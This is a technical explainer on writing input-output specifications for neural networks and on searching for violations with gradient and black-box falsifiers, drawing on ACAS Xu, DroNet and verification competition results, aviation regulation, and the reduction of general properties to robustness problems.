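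An input-output specification for a pedestrian detector is hard to write because the set of inputs is hard to describe. Suppose an engineer tries to describe "images that contain a pedestrian" by giving a range for each pixel. One photograph shows a large figure in dark clothes against a white wall, and another shows a figure in white against a dark hedge. To include both, the ranges must let almost every pixel vary from dark to bright. The resulting box contains nearly every possible image, including empty streets, for which "pedestrian" is the wrong answer. Narrower ranges would leave out one of the photographs. Geng and colleagues argued that a more elaborate formula would be no easier to write than the detector itself. A robustness specification avoids this difficulty because it covers only very small changes to the pixels of a labelled image, which do not alter what the image shows.

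Engineers can still write properties that do not describe what an image network's inputs show. The DroNet property can apply to all images because it only relates the steering angle to the collision probability. The self-driving benchmark in Shriver and colleagues' survey limits the network's output on images near given ones, such as versions with changed brightness or contrast. But "all images" includes random noise that no camera would record, and the benchmark's limits do not cover images far from the given ones. Engineers cannot use either kind of property to require the drone to stop whenever a person is in front of it.

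Physical measurements can define a more meaningful set of images. In the benchmark MetaRoom, the input set contains views of an indoor object from slightly different camera positions. The benchmark uses a dense three-dimensional scan to calculate these views, then lets each pixel vary between the lowest and highest value it reaches in them. The camera moves by only about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by only 0.00025 degrees. Because the pixels can vary independently, the set also contains images that no camera position would produce, and a network could fail the check on one of these.

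### Input sets defined by a generative model

A generative model is a network that produces images from a short list of numbers. If an engineer places one in front of the network under test, the combined network takes those numbers as its input, so a range for each number can describe a complicated set of images. Three competition benchmarks use this setup.

The distribution-shift benchmark uses handwritten digits that are sheared, or slanted to one side. The generative model takes an image of a digit and a description of the distortion in the model's internal coordinates, and returns the distorted image. The input set is a ball in those coordinates around a typical distortion, and the classifier must identify the digit correctly for every point in the ball. This is still a robustness property, since the classifier must assign the same class to all these variations of a given image. But shearing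 moves whole strokes, and a box that let each pixel change enough to allow this would also contain images of other digits.

LinearizeNN goes further and specifies the behaviour of a controller. The network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using a camera image. With the generative model attached, the combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, the angle of its heading, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that stand for changes in the surroundings. The property requires the steering output to stay close to a simple linear formula:

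Ax + b + L ≤ N(x) ≤ Ax + b + U.

Here L and U are the lower and upper margins of error. If the property holds for a region of states, engineers can analyse the linear formula instead of the network in that region. The requirement depends on where the aircraft is, so engineers could not have written it in terms of pixels.

The guarantee covers only the images the generative model can produce. Two numbers have to represent every difference in light, weather and surface that the camera might encounter. If the model never produces wet tarmac or a long shadow, a proof about the combined network does not show how the controller would respond to one. The model may also generate the wrong image for a given position, so a counterexample may reveal a fault in the model rather than in the controller.

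In the cGAN benchmark, a generator draws a scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The property requires the estimate to be close to the requested distance. If it fails, either network may be at fault. If it holds, both could still be wrong, for example if the generator draws every vehicle too close and the second network overestimates every distance by the same amount.

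Specifications for text depend on learned models in a similar way. The safeNLP specifications use sentences altered without changing their meaning, partly by a language model. Another network turns each version into a list of 30 numbers. The input set is the smallest box that contains all the versions of one sentence, and the classifier must give every point in it the same class. In one of the two data sets, the sentences are users' questions about whether they are talking to a robot. The box could miss a new way of asking this, and it could also contain a sentence with a different meaning.

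### Properties stated over human concepts

Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose to state requirements in terms that people use to describe images. Their main example is the rule that a red, octagonal traffic sign is a stop sign. The network outputs no score for "red" or "octagonal", but a network trained to recognise stop signs probably detects both in its hidden layers. Dankworth and Schwalbe would use a few labelled images to train a small linear classifier for each concept, and attach it to a hidden layer without changing the network's weights. The extended network then outputs scores for the concepts as well as the classes, so the rule becomes a condition on its outputs.

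To search for violations, they turn the rule into a number between 0 and 1. One option they give replaces "and" with the smaller of two scores and "not" with 1 minus the score. Suppose an image scores 0.9 for red, 0.8 for octagonal and 0.3 for stop sign. It violates the rule to the degree that it is red, octagonal and not a stop sign, which is the smallest of 0.9, 0.8 and 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The rule is therefore true to degree 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. An ordinary adversarial attack can change the image step by step to push this number towards zero.

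This search finds different faults from an attack on the class alone. An ordinary attack succeeds as soon as the network stops classifying the image as a stop sign, even if it also stops detecting red, which makes its outputs consistent with the rule. An attack on the rule succeeds only if the network still detects "red" and "octagonal" but not "stop sign". Testing the reverse rule, that a sign without eight sides is not a stop sign, can reveal an image that the network still classifies as a stop sign although it no longer detects an octagon. A test of the class alone would record no fault there.

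Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that every output that violates a rule about a class also counts as a success for an ordinary attack on that class. They describe the violating outputs as a smaller search space and expect this to make the search more efficient. The proof does not establish that, because outputs in a smaller set can also be harder to find. Their position paper reports no experiments, but they plan tests on digits, traffic signs and everyday photographs.

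The method also relies on the concept classifiers, which make mistakes. If a change to the image turns the sign grey and the classifier still reports red, the search has found a violation of the rule, but not the kind the engineer was looking for. Dankworth and Schwalbe think fooling the concept classifiers will probably be easier, generally, than breaking the network's logic. Retraining the network on the images found could also change the hidden layers so much that the concept classifiers stop working. Concepts allow a richer condition on the outputs, but the search still starts from a given image and stays close to it, so the input set is the same kind of neighbourhood as in a robustness specification.

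### What aviation guidance and EU law require

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, covers both kinds of requirement in its guidance. In a 2026 paper on its approach to AI, it describes AI assurance as evidence that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. Assurance includes defining requirements, verifying them and testing robustness. The operational domain corresponds to an input set and the intended function to a condition on the outputs, so the overall aim is close to an input-output specification. A developer with only robustness results would still lack evidence that the network performs its intended function.

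According to NASA slides from 2021, EASA's first guidelines list among the main challenges the lack of any guarantee of robustness or of the absence of "unintended function". A set of properties can support a guarantee that there is no unintended function only for the inputs it covers.

Detailed European rules are still in preparation. EASA has proposed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems (Chapter III, Section 2). According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency published this proposal in November 2025 and closed the public consultation in March 2026. In September 2026, EASA had still not responded to the comments. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

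EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation equipment, and its American partner, SAE International, are writing a separate standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) described the draft as a "process standard" for development and certification and invited comments until mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's August 2025 slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), give June 2026 as the target for publication, while EUROCAE listed the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

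The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will apply later than first planned. The European Parliament approved the delay on 16 June 2026, according to the law firm Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone high-risk systems, including those used in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in products covered by EU sectoral law.

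## How does a falsifier search for a violation, and where is robustness built into it?

Most falsifiers search by optimisation. They calculate a number that measures how close an input comes to breaking the requirement, change the input to bring it closer, and repeat until the requirement fails or time runs out. Adversarial attacks work this way too, but four of their parts suit only local robustness. With little programming, an engineer can replace those parts and keep the rest of the algorithm, turning the attack into a search for violations of almost any input-output property. How often the search succeeds depends mainly on the number of inputs, the kind of layers in the network and where the counterexamples lie.

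### Projected gradient descent as an attack

Projected gradient descent is a widely used attack, which Boetius and colleagues call BIM after an early version, the basic iterative method. It needs an input x with a known correct class c, a radius ε, a step size α and a loss, which is the number that training tries to make small. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss:

L(y, c) = log(1 + Σ exp(y_j − y_c)), with the sum over every class j other than c.

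The loss is close to zero when the correct class leads by a wide margin, and it grows as the other classes catch up. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, whereas the attack leaves the weights alone and changes the input to raise it:

1. Start at x, or at a random point in the box of radius ε around it.
2. Run the network and calculate the gradient of the loss, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each input increases.
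3. Move every coordinate by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the box: if a coordinate has gone past xᵢ − ε or xᵢ + ε, set it to that limit.
5. Run the network again. Stop if the class is no longer c; otherwise go back to step 2, up to a fixed number of steps.

For example, suppose a classifier has two inputs and two classes, and class A's score exceeds class B's by 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.3. At the input (0.5, 0.5) the difference is 0.2, so the classifier outputs A. Lowering x₁ and raising x₂ both increase the loss, so the attack does both, in steps of 0.04. The first step reaches (0.46, 0.54), where the difference is 0.08, and the second reaches (0.42, 0.58), where it is −0.04. The classifier now outputs B, so if the radius is 0.1, the attack has found a counterexample.

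With a radius of 0.05, the second step leaves the box and the projection moves it back to the corner (0.45, 0.55), where A still leads by 0.05. Every later step ends at the same corner, so the attack finds no counterexample. None exists in this box, because the lead is a linear function and is lowest at that corner. A real network's function is nonlinear, and an attack can get stuck in the same way while a counterexample exists elsewhere in the box.

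### Four assumptions that fail for a score limit

Property 1 for ACAS Xu requires the clear-of-conflict score, y₁, to be at most 1500 when the intruder is distant and much slower. An unmodified attack cannot search for violations of this property, for four reasons.

The attack starts from an input whose correct class is known, but property 1 supplies no such input. This assumption is the easiest to drop, because the attack can start from any point in the property's input set. Several random starting points are better than one.

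The search region is a ball with the same radius in every coordinate, but the inputs have very different ranges. In property 1, each angle covers a full circle, about 6.28 radians, while the intruder's speed can vary by 60 feet per second. A step of 0.5 in every input would be a twelfth of an angle's range but less than a hundredth of the speed's. Rescaling every input range to width 1 solves this, and the projection in step 4 works for a box of any shape. The limits must be finite, but Bauer-Marquart and colleagues write property 1 with no upper limit on the distance or the ownship's speed, so an engineer has to add limits before the search can start.

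The loss depends only on differences between scores, so following its gradient does not necessarily raise y₁. An attack on the advisory "clear of conflict" can succeed by raising y₁ or by lowering another score, but only raising y₁ brings property 1 closer to failing. The engineer must also reverse the signs of the scores, because ACAS Xu chooses the advisory with the lowest score and ordinary attacks are designed for networks that choose the highest.

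Finally, the attack stops when the class changes, so it can report a false violation or miss a real one. Suppose the scores go from (1200, 1210, 1400, 1450, 1430) to (1205, 1190, 1400, 1450, 1430). The advisory changes from clear of conflict to weak left and the attack reports success, although y₁ is still far below 1500. If the scores rise to (1600, 1650, 1700, 1720, 1690) instead, property 1 fails, but the attack continues because the advisory is still clear of conflict.

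The loss cannot replace the stopping test, even for robustness, because a wrong answer can have a lower loss than a right one. If there are three classes and the first is correct, scores of (1.0, 0.9, 0.9) give the right answer with a loss of about 1.03, while scores of (1.0, 1.1, −5) give the wrong answer with a loss of about 0.75. An attack that raises the loss may therefore move away from a counterexample. A better quantity to optimise would have a sign that shows whether the property holds at an input.

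### A number that is negative exactly at violations

The satisfaction function has that feature. To build one, Bauer-Marquart and colleagues require the output set to have a fixed logical form, in which "and" joins a list of clauses and "or" joins the conditions within each clause. Any combination of "and" and "or" has an equivalent in this form, although it may be longer. Every condition reads g(y) ≥ 0 for some function g of the outputs. With g_jk as the k-th condition in clause j, the satisfaction function is

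f(y) = min over j of ( max over k of g_jk(y) ).

"Or" becomes a maximum because one satisfied condition is enough, and "and" becomes a minimum because one failed clause is enough to violate the property. The proof that f is negative exactly when y lies outside the output set has two halves:

- *If y lies outside the set*, at least one clause fails. All the conditions in that clause fail, so all their values are negative, and so is the largest of them. The minimum over the clauses is at most this value, so f(y) < 0.
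- *If y lies in the set*, every clause contains a condition that holds, with a value of at least zero. The maximum in every clause is therefore at least zero, and so is the smallest of these maxima. So f(y) ≥ 0.

It follows that a network violates a property exactly when f(N(x)) is negative for some x in the input set.

Property 1 has a single condition, so f = 1500 − y₁. Property 2 forbids clear of conflict from having the highest score. It has one clause with four conditions, so f is the largest of y₂, …, y₅ minus y₁. Suppose the network returns (0.4, 0.1, 0.3, −0.2, 0.2) for some input. The four differences are −0.3, −0.1, −0.6 and −0.2, so f = −0.1. Because f is negative, the input is a counterexample.

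Property 7, which forbids strong turns, needs both operations. The first clause requires at least one advisory that is not a strong turn to score no higher than strong left, and the second requires the same for strong right. For the scores (0.5, 0.2, 0.3, 0.25, 0.1), the first clause gives 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05 and the second gives 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1. The smaller value, −0.1, indicates a violation because the network advises a strong right turn.

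The definition in SpecRepair also takes the minimum over all the properties in a specification, which is valid only if they share an input set. Property 10 requires the clear-of-conflict advisory when the intruder is far away, and property 3 forbids it when the intruder is close and directly ahead. Their satisfaction functions are opposites, f₃ = −f₁₀, so the minimum is negative at every input except where both are zero. A search that combined them would therefore report a violation almost everywhere. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues prove their theorem for one property at a time, and a search must likewise check each property separately, on its own input set.

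A property has many satisfaction functions, and some are useless for searching. A function that returns 0 for every permitted output and −1 for every other output meets the definition of Boetius and colleagues, but its values do not show whether a search is getting closer to a violation. The minimum and maximum construction avoids this problem because its value usually changes gradually as the outputs approach the limit.

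### Minimising it with gradients

With a satisfaction function f, the four changes to the attack are to start at random points in the input set, project onto that set, move in the direction that lowers f(N(x)), and stop when that value is negative. Boetius and colleagues describe falsification by projected gradient descent as a local search for the minimum of the satisfaction function.

At almost every input, the minimum and maximum select a single condition, and the gradient of f is the gradient of that condition. Suppose that for property 2 the scores are (0.2, 0.1, 0.3, −0.2, 0.25), so f = y₃ − y₁ = 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. The first step raises y₁ and lowers y₃, bringing both to 0.24. Now y₅, still at 0.25, is the highest of the other scores, so f = 0.01 and the second step follows the gradient of y₅ − y₁ instead. This step raises y₁ to 0.28 and lowers y₅ to 0.21. The highest of the other scores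 is again y₃, at 0.24, so f = −0.04 and the input violates the property.

Shriver and colleagues instead rewrite the network and the property so that engineers can search for a violation with existing attack programs, without modifying them.

Das, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing*, give two reasons for avoiding gradients: they require the derivatives of a complicated function, and a network with ReLU units may have no gradient at some inputs. Neither is a serious obstacle for ordinary networks. Standard software calculates the derivatives automatically, and the inputs without a gradient lie on thin boundaries that a search almost never hits exactly. A greater danger is that the search settles in a local minimum that is not below zero.

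Gradients fail for some kinds of layer. The traffic-sign benchmark uses networks with the sign function, which returns only −1 or 1. Its derivative is zero wherever it exists, so the plain gradient gives no direction. Violations are still common in this benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the competition in 2025 and 2026, found them in 43 of the 45 problems in 2025. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 it found 36, vibecheck found 22, PyRAT found one, and no other tool solved any of the problems.

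### Searching without gradients

A black-box search uses only the network's inputs and outputs. SpecAttack, the search in SpecRepair, passes the satisfaction function and the limits of the input set to a general-purpose global optimiser, which Bauer-Marquart and colleagues chose by experiment. The optimiser needs no information about the layers, so the same program works for any kind of network. The SpecRepair paper reports that SpecAttack often finds counterexamples much faster than other approaches. It also compares SpecAttack with DL2, an earlier tool that accepts specifications beyond robustness and passes them to a basin-hopping optimiser, which alternates between local descent and random jumps.

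Bauer-Marquart and colleagues add that their search scales to large networks, whereas methods that translate the network into logical formulas do not. This is plausible as the number of weights grows, because a larger network makes each run slower but does not necessarily require more runs. In the worst case, however, the number of runs a black-box search needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, whatever strategy it uses. Suppose violations occur only when every input is in a particular half of its range. With five inputs, the violations fill 1/32 of the box, and a few dozen random samples will probably hit one. With 30 inputs, they fill less than a billionth of it.

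Das and colleagues use the property to direct the sampling. Their program reads the formula and chooses one output to push up or down. Both property 1 and property 2 require y₁ to be at most something, so the program looks for inputs with a high y₁. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a number of random inputs from the current box and run the network on each. Stop if any of them violates the property.
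2. Rank the samples by the chosen output, with the best sample from earlier rounds included, and divide them into a few good ones and the rest.
3. Pick one good sample and one coordinate at random. Move the limits of the box in that coordinate to random values between the good sample and the bad ones, so that the box shrinks around the good sample.

The program gives up when every side of the box is shorter than a set length or time runs out.

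Raising y₁ is the same as lowering the satisfaction function for property 1, but it is only a rule of thumb for property 2. Suppose one sample has a y₁ of 0.9 and a highest other score of 1.0, while a second has 0.39 and 0.4. The satisfaction function is 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second, so the second is much closer to a violation. The sampler ranks the first higher because its y₁ is higher, and may shrink the box away from the second. The rule also treats conditions joined by "and" the same as conditions joined by "or", although one failed condition is enough to violate an "and", while an "or" is violated only if all its conditions fail.

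Das and colleagues used the rule to test all 45 ACAS Xu networks against the ten properties, and found every violation that the other tools in their comparison had reported. They found most of these violations faster than the verifiers nnenum and Neurify did, often by orders of magnitude. They therefore suggest running the falsifier first and using a verifier only on the remaining problems.

SobolBox follows a similar idea with more stages. It begins with a Sobol sequence, which spreads points more evenly than random sampling, and checks each point for a violation. It then selects the points with the highest or lowest outputs and improves them with a particle swarm, a wide search in which many candidate points move around and share their best results. A local optimiser refines what the swarm finds. Finally, SobolBox searches the area around the best points with an attack that needs only the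 network's decisions. The developer assumes that violations are most likely where the outputs are most extreme. This is certain for a limit on one score, because if any input's score exceeds the limit, the highest score does too. The assumption may be wrong for comparisons between scores, for the same reason as the rule that Das and colleagues use.

### Which searches find the violations?

The 2026 competition allows a rough comparison of three approaches. SuperSimple uses projected gradient descent, so its results show how many violations a plain gradient search can find. SobolBox uses black-box search. α,β-CROWN quickly calculates bounds on the outputs and combines this with branch and bound, which splits a problem into smaller ones until it can settle each of them. The table gives the number of violations each tool found, from the results published by Ladner and colleagues.

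| Benchmark | Inputs | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple | SobolBox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 47 | 38 | 42 |
| safeNLP | 30 | 662 | 662 | 203 |
| SAT ReLU | 2 to 100 | 50 | 34 | 49 |
| ml4acopf | 22 to 402 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Distribution shift | 792 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| CIFAR100 | 3,072 | 33 | 33 | not entered |
| SoundnessBench | about 12,000 | 45 | 0 | not entered |

α,β-CROWN settled every ACAS Xu and safeNLP problem, so 47 and 662 are the true totals for those two. With the five inputs of ACAS Xu, sampling found slightly more violations than gradient descent. With the 30 inputs of safeNLP, gradient descent found all of them and sampling fewer than a third. A single gradient shows how to change all 30 inputs at once, while a black-box search has to work this out from many separate runs. The distribution-shift benchmark looks like an exception, but 784 of its inputs are the pixels of a fixed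 image, which leaves only eight that can vary.

On ordinary image classifiers, gradient descent found almost as many violations as the best verifiers. SuperSimple found all 33 known violations in CIFAR100, 126 of 127 in CORA, and 35 of 39 in TinyImageNet. Over the whole regular track it found 1,007 violations, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN. It found none in ml4acopf, but that benchmark's proposers had adjusted its problems until a simple gradient attack failed on them.

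A search finds far more violations when its designer takes the structure of the problem into account. The SAT ReLU networks encode logic puzzles whose solutions consist only of zeros and ones, and a search over all the values in between almost never hits such a point exactly. SobolBox found 10 of the 50 violations in 2025. For 2026 its developer added a mode that tries only zeros and ones, and it found 49.

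Excluding start-up time, α,β-CROWN took about a third of a second on most of the violated ACAS Xu problems. SobolBox found all of its 42 violations within half a second, and it spent over a minute on most of the problems where it found none. Apparently, its first pass of evenly spread points found all 42 and the optimisation added nothing. The order of the results suggests that 39 of the 47 violations concern property 2, so success on ACAS Xu mostly shows that a tool can find one common kind of failure.

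Two gradient searches can also find different violations. The tool n2v, which includes projected gradient descent, and SuperSimple each found 38 ACAS Xu violations, but SuperSimple missed one that n2v found in 0.05 seconds, and n2v missed one that SuperSimple found in 1.2 seconds. Different starting points and step sizes may be enough to explain this, so an engineer has good reason to repeat a search with new settings.

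### What a failed search shows

A search that returns nothing proves nothing, although it can be evidence of varying strength.

With three ReLU units, a network with one input between 0 and 1 can have a satisfaction function that is positive everywhere except in a dip 0.001 wide. Outside the dip, the slope of the function leads away from it or past it, so gradient descent finds the violation only if it starts inside. One random start has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it, and a thousand random starts have a chance of about 63%.

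When random sampling finds no violations, an engineer can quantify the evidence. If violations filled at least 0.1% of the input set, 3,000 independent, evenly distributed samples would miss all of them less than 5% of the time. Finding none in a search of this size therefore supports the conclusion that violations fill less than 0.1% of the set. Some may still exist, and they may not be rare in use, because an aircraft does not encounter all situations equally often. A failed gradient search does not support even this conclusion, because its samples are neither independent nor evenly distributed.

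SoundnessBench tests tools on problems with planted counterexamples, which are designed to be hard to find with standard methods such as projected gradient descent. The team behind α,β-CROWN created it because nobody knows the right answer to many difficult benchmark problems, so a false proof can go unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample.

All 50 problems in the 2025 version had a counterexample, and α,β-CROWN found every one. Of the other verifiers, NeuralSAT found 30 and declared 12 of the remaining problems safe, while CORA found none and declared 18 safe. Kaulen and colleagues report that the organisers counted the results twice. They counted these 30 false proofs as correct when they required counterexamples to violate the property without any tolerance, and as incorrect only when they allowed a tolerance of 0.000001. In 2026 SuperSimple found none of the planted counterexamples,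 but n2v found 14, so a simpler search can find some of them.

α,β-CROWN's result comes with the caveat that its own team designed the test. But there is also a technical reason why a verifier can find what an attack misses. Branch and bound divides the input set into parts and calculates a lower limit on the satisfaction function for each. It discards every part where the limit is at least zero, because no counterexample can be there, and splits the others further. The search is thus forced towards the places where a violation is still possible, even if every slope leads elsewhere.

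Planted counterexamples are weak evidence of how often ordinary networks have hidden ones. The ViT benchmark of image classifiers provides some evidence in favour of gradient search. It excludes every problem for which projected gradient descent found a counterexample using 100 steps and 1,000 restarts. None of the tools found a violation in the remaining 200 problems in either 2025 or 2026, and in 2026 α,β-CROWN proved that 123 of them had none. The gradient search is therefore not known to have missed any violations. It may work better on these networks than on others, though, because their training included the same kind of attack.

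Failed searches can mislead on ordinary networks too, as results on ACAS Xu show. On one of the 47 violated problems in 2026, SobolBox, SuperSimple, n2v and NeuralSAT all failed to find a counterexample within the time limit, and nnenum gave a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in half a second. An engineer who had run only the first four tools would have had no sign that the network was unsafe. Because a search can miss counterexamples, SpecRepair runs a verifier whenever its own search finds none, and resumes the repair if the verifier finds one.

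## Can any input-output specification be turned into a robustness specification?

An engineer can rewrite almost any input-output specification as a set of robustness specifications by adding layers to the network. Shriver and colleagues published a method for this in 2021, with a tool called DNNF that applies it. The method is the strongest objection to the view that robustness attacks are too narrow for safety properties. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues took that view in the same year and do not cite the method.

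DNNF changes the network rather than adapting the attack. This is a reduction, meaning the new robustness problems have a violation exactly when the original problem has one.

### How the reduction works

The method has six steps:

1. **Negate the property.** The result describes the counterexamples instead of the desired behaviour.
2. **Put the negation in disjunctive normal form.** This is a list of alternatives joined by "or", each made up of linear inequalities joined by "and".
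3. **Make one problem for each alternative.** A counterexample to any of these problems is a counterexample to the original property.
4. **Add a layer in front.** For an input with lower limit l and upper limit u, this layer computes x = l + (u − l)z, where z runs from 0 to 1. An attack can then search the unit cube, in which every coordinate lies between 0 and 1.
5. **Pass the inputs forward.** The network returns its inputs alongside its outputs, so the inequalities can mention both.
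6. **Add two layers behind.** The first has one ReLU unit for each inequality. If the inequality is a·v ≤ b, where v lists the outputs and inputs, the unit computes max(0, a·v − b), which is zero exactly when the inequality holds. The second layer returns two numbers: the sum s of these units, which is the score for "no violation", and a constant 0, which is the score for "violation".

The extended network is a two-class classifier. Its robustness property requires the first score to exceed the second throughout the unit cube. In the maximum norm, this cube is a ball of radius 0.5 around the point whose coordinates are all 0.5. The new property is therefore local robustness even in the narrow sense, with "no violation" as the desired class.

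With only two classes, a wrong answer can no longer have a lower loss than a right one. The cross-entropy loss is then log(1 + exp(−s)), which rises as s falls and is highest at s = 0, where the violations are.

The number of problems depends on how the property combines its conditions. If the property is a list of clauses joined by "and", as in SpecRepair, each clause produces one problem. Property 3 for ACAS Xu, which forbids "clear of conflict", becomes a single problem with four added ReLU units. Property 7, which forbids both strong turns, becomes two problems. Ordinary local robustness for a digit classifier becomes nine, one for each wrong digit. The number can grow quickly for other forms. Ten options joined by "or", each with two conditions joined by "and", can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 problems.

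### The drone example

A counterexample to the DroNet property is an image that combines a low collision probability P with a steering angle S beyond 5 degrees in either direction:

(P ≤ 0.1 and S > 5) or (P ≤ 0.1 and S < −5).

The two alternatives give two problems. DroNet's pixel values already lie between 0 and 1, so the layer in front changes nothing. Apart from a small adjustment for the strict inequalities, the sums in the two problems are

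s₁ = max(0, P − 0.1) + max(0, 5 − S)

s₂ = max(0, P − 0.1) + max(0, S + 5).

The table shows the sums for five possible outputs.

| P | S | s₁ | s₂ | Original property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2 | 3.2 | 7.2 | Holds |
| 0.05 | 2 | 3 | 7 | Holds |
| 0.30 | 30 | 0.2 | 35.2 | Holds |
| 0.05 | 7 | 0 | 12 | Violated |
| 0.05 | 30 | 0 | 35 | Violated |

In the third row, the drone turns sharply but also predicts a likely collision, so the property allows the turn. The first sum is small because only the probability would have to change to violate the property. An attack on the first problem would try to change the image so that P falls to 0.1 while S stays above 5.

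The sums can never be negative, so the score for "violation" can equal the score for "no violation" but never exceed it. Shriver and colleagues count a tie as a violation. An engineer who connects another attack program has to check how it handles ties, because one that chooses the first of two equal scores would report "no violation" for every input.

### What the theorem says and assumes

Shriver and colleagues prove that the original network satisfies its property if and only if every extended network satisfies its robustness property. The proof combines three facts:

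- The front layer can produce every input in the region that the alternative describes.
- The sum s is zero exactly when all the inequalities in the alternative hold.
- The original property fails exactly when at least one alternative holds for some input.

The theorem assumes that the conditions on the inputs and outputs describe unions of convex polytopes, which are regions bounded by flat faces, and that each polytope is given as a list of linear inequalities. A box is a convex polytope, and so is the set of images in which the total change to all the pixels stays below a limit. The unit cube covers only the smallest box around such a set, so the ReLU units after the network check the remaining conditions. For example, if two inputs between 0 and 1 must add up to at most 1, an extra unit computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). The result is positive for any point outside the permitted triangle,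 so an attack cannot return that point as a counterexample.

SpecRepair's definition is more general because it covers any condition that a program can compute from the outputs. For instance, the requirement y₁² + y₂² ≤ 1 describes a disc, which no finite number of polytopes can match exactly. An engineer could still add a layer that computes y₁² + y₂² and then set a linear limit on the result, much as the power-grid benchmark ml4acopf does.

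The assumption about numbers concerns strict inequalities. A ReLU unit is zero when S is exactly 5, although the property allows that angle. The method therefore replaces "S > 5" with "S is at least the next number above 5 that the computer can represent". In the common 32-bit format, that number is about 5.0000005. The real numbers have no such next number, so the proof applies only to finite-precision number formats. The proof also assumes that the sums in the added layers are exact, but a computer may round them. An engineer can guard against false counterexamples by running the original network once on each input the attack returns.

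Because the equivalence holds in both directions, a verifier that proves every new problem also proves the original property. *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) describes a framework that rewrites networks and properties for 13 verifiers. In its example, whenever a classifier for pictures of clothing answers "coat", its score for "pullover" must be at least as high as its score for "sneaker". The verifier MIPVerify accepts only robustness properties, so it can take the rewritten version of this requirement but not the original.

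Of 223 possible pairings of a verifier with a benchmark, 68 worked without DNNV and 166 worked with it. The reduction accounts for only part of this gain. DNNV also translates file formats and simplifies networks, for example by merging two layers into one, and most of the benchmarks already contained only robustness properties.

### Mild and severe violations look the same

The rewritten problem cannot distinguish a mild violation from a severe one. This is an inference from the formulas, not a finding that Shriver and colleagues report. Every ReLU unit is zero at a violation, so the sum is zero however far the output lies beyond the limit. The last two rows of the drone table therefore have the same first sum, although an angle of 7 degrees barely exceeds the limit and an angle of 30 degrees is a sharp turn. The gradient at a violation is usually zero too, so an attack cannot use it to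 find a worse violation.

For Property 1 of ACAS Xu, the rewritten problem returns 0 whether the score for "clear of conflict" is 1501 or 3000, while the satisfaction function returns −1 and −1500 respectively. A search that minimises the satisfaction function can therefore continue past the first violation towards the most-violating counterexample. This matters for repair because Bauer-Marquart and colleagues had more success with severe counterexamples.

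The satisfaction function does not always rank violations sensibly either. For the first drone problem, it is the larger of P − 0.1 and 5 − S. At P = 0.05, this gives −0.05 for turns of both 7 and 30 degrees, because the probability is close to its limit. If the engineer measures the probability in percentage points, the values become −2 and −5, and the sharper turn counts as worse. The choice of units therefore affects which violation counts as the most severe, though not whether an output violates the property.

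A different final layer would avoid the loss of information. It could return the largest of the unclipped differences a·v − b instead of the sum of the ReLU units. ReLU units can also compute this maximum, since max(p, q) = q + max(0, p − q). The score for "no violation" would then be negative inside the violating region, and ties would occur only at its edge. But many attacks stop at their first success, so the engineer would also have to let the attack continue. With the original construction, the engineer can still calculate the severity of each counterexample afterwards, but cannot direct the search towards severe ones.

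### How well attacks work after the reduction

Shriver and colleagues ran five adversarial attacks and TensorFuzz, which tries randomly altered inputs, on the rewritten problems. They compared these tools with verifiers, mainly four from 2017 and 2018, and gave each tool up to an hour per problem.

The driving benchmark has 50 properties that limit the output of a self-driving car network near given images, each checked on a small network and on one with eight times as many neurons. The attacks found violations in 82 of the 100 problems. The verifiers found violations in 33, all of which the attacks found too. Neurify was the only verifier to find any, all on the small network, and it ran out of memory on the large one. The attacks were hardly slower on the large network, with a median time to a violation of 20.7 seconds, compared with 20.2 on the small one.

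Ten properties require the scores of two chosen digits to be closer to each other than either is to the score of a third. Checking each property on two networks gives 20 problems. Two attacks and TensorFuzz each found violations in all 20, and the verifiers found them in 17.

Ten properties limit the steering angle of the drone network DroNet for different ranges of collision probability. Two attacks found violations of all ten. The verifiers found none because they could not process DroNet's structure.

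On ACAS Xu, the attacks and TensorFuzz found three violations that the verifiers had missed. The verifiers did well on these small networks, and Neurify was often faster.

The median time to find a violation, across all the benchmarks and search tools, was 16 seconds. No tool was best on every benchmark. TensorFuzz found more violations than any of the attacks did on the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, but none on the driving networks, which have 30,000 inputs. The DeepFool attack found 44 violations on the small driving network and none on the large one. Shriver and colleagues recommend running several attacks in parallel and stopping at the first violation.

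The driving results are the most informative, because the properties cover only images near real ones and at least one verifier could process the networks. The digit and drone properties apply to all possible images, including random noise. Ordinary training does not optimize a network to satisfy such a property on noise, so violations may be easy to find and have little bearing on normal use. The drone result shows only that the verifiers of the time could not read the network. None of the experiments compares the reduction with the simpler approach of changing the attack's code.

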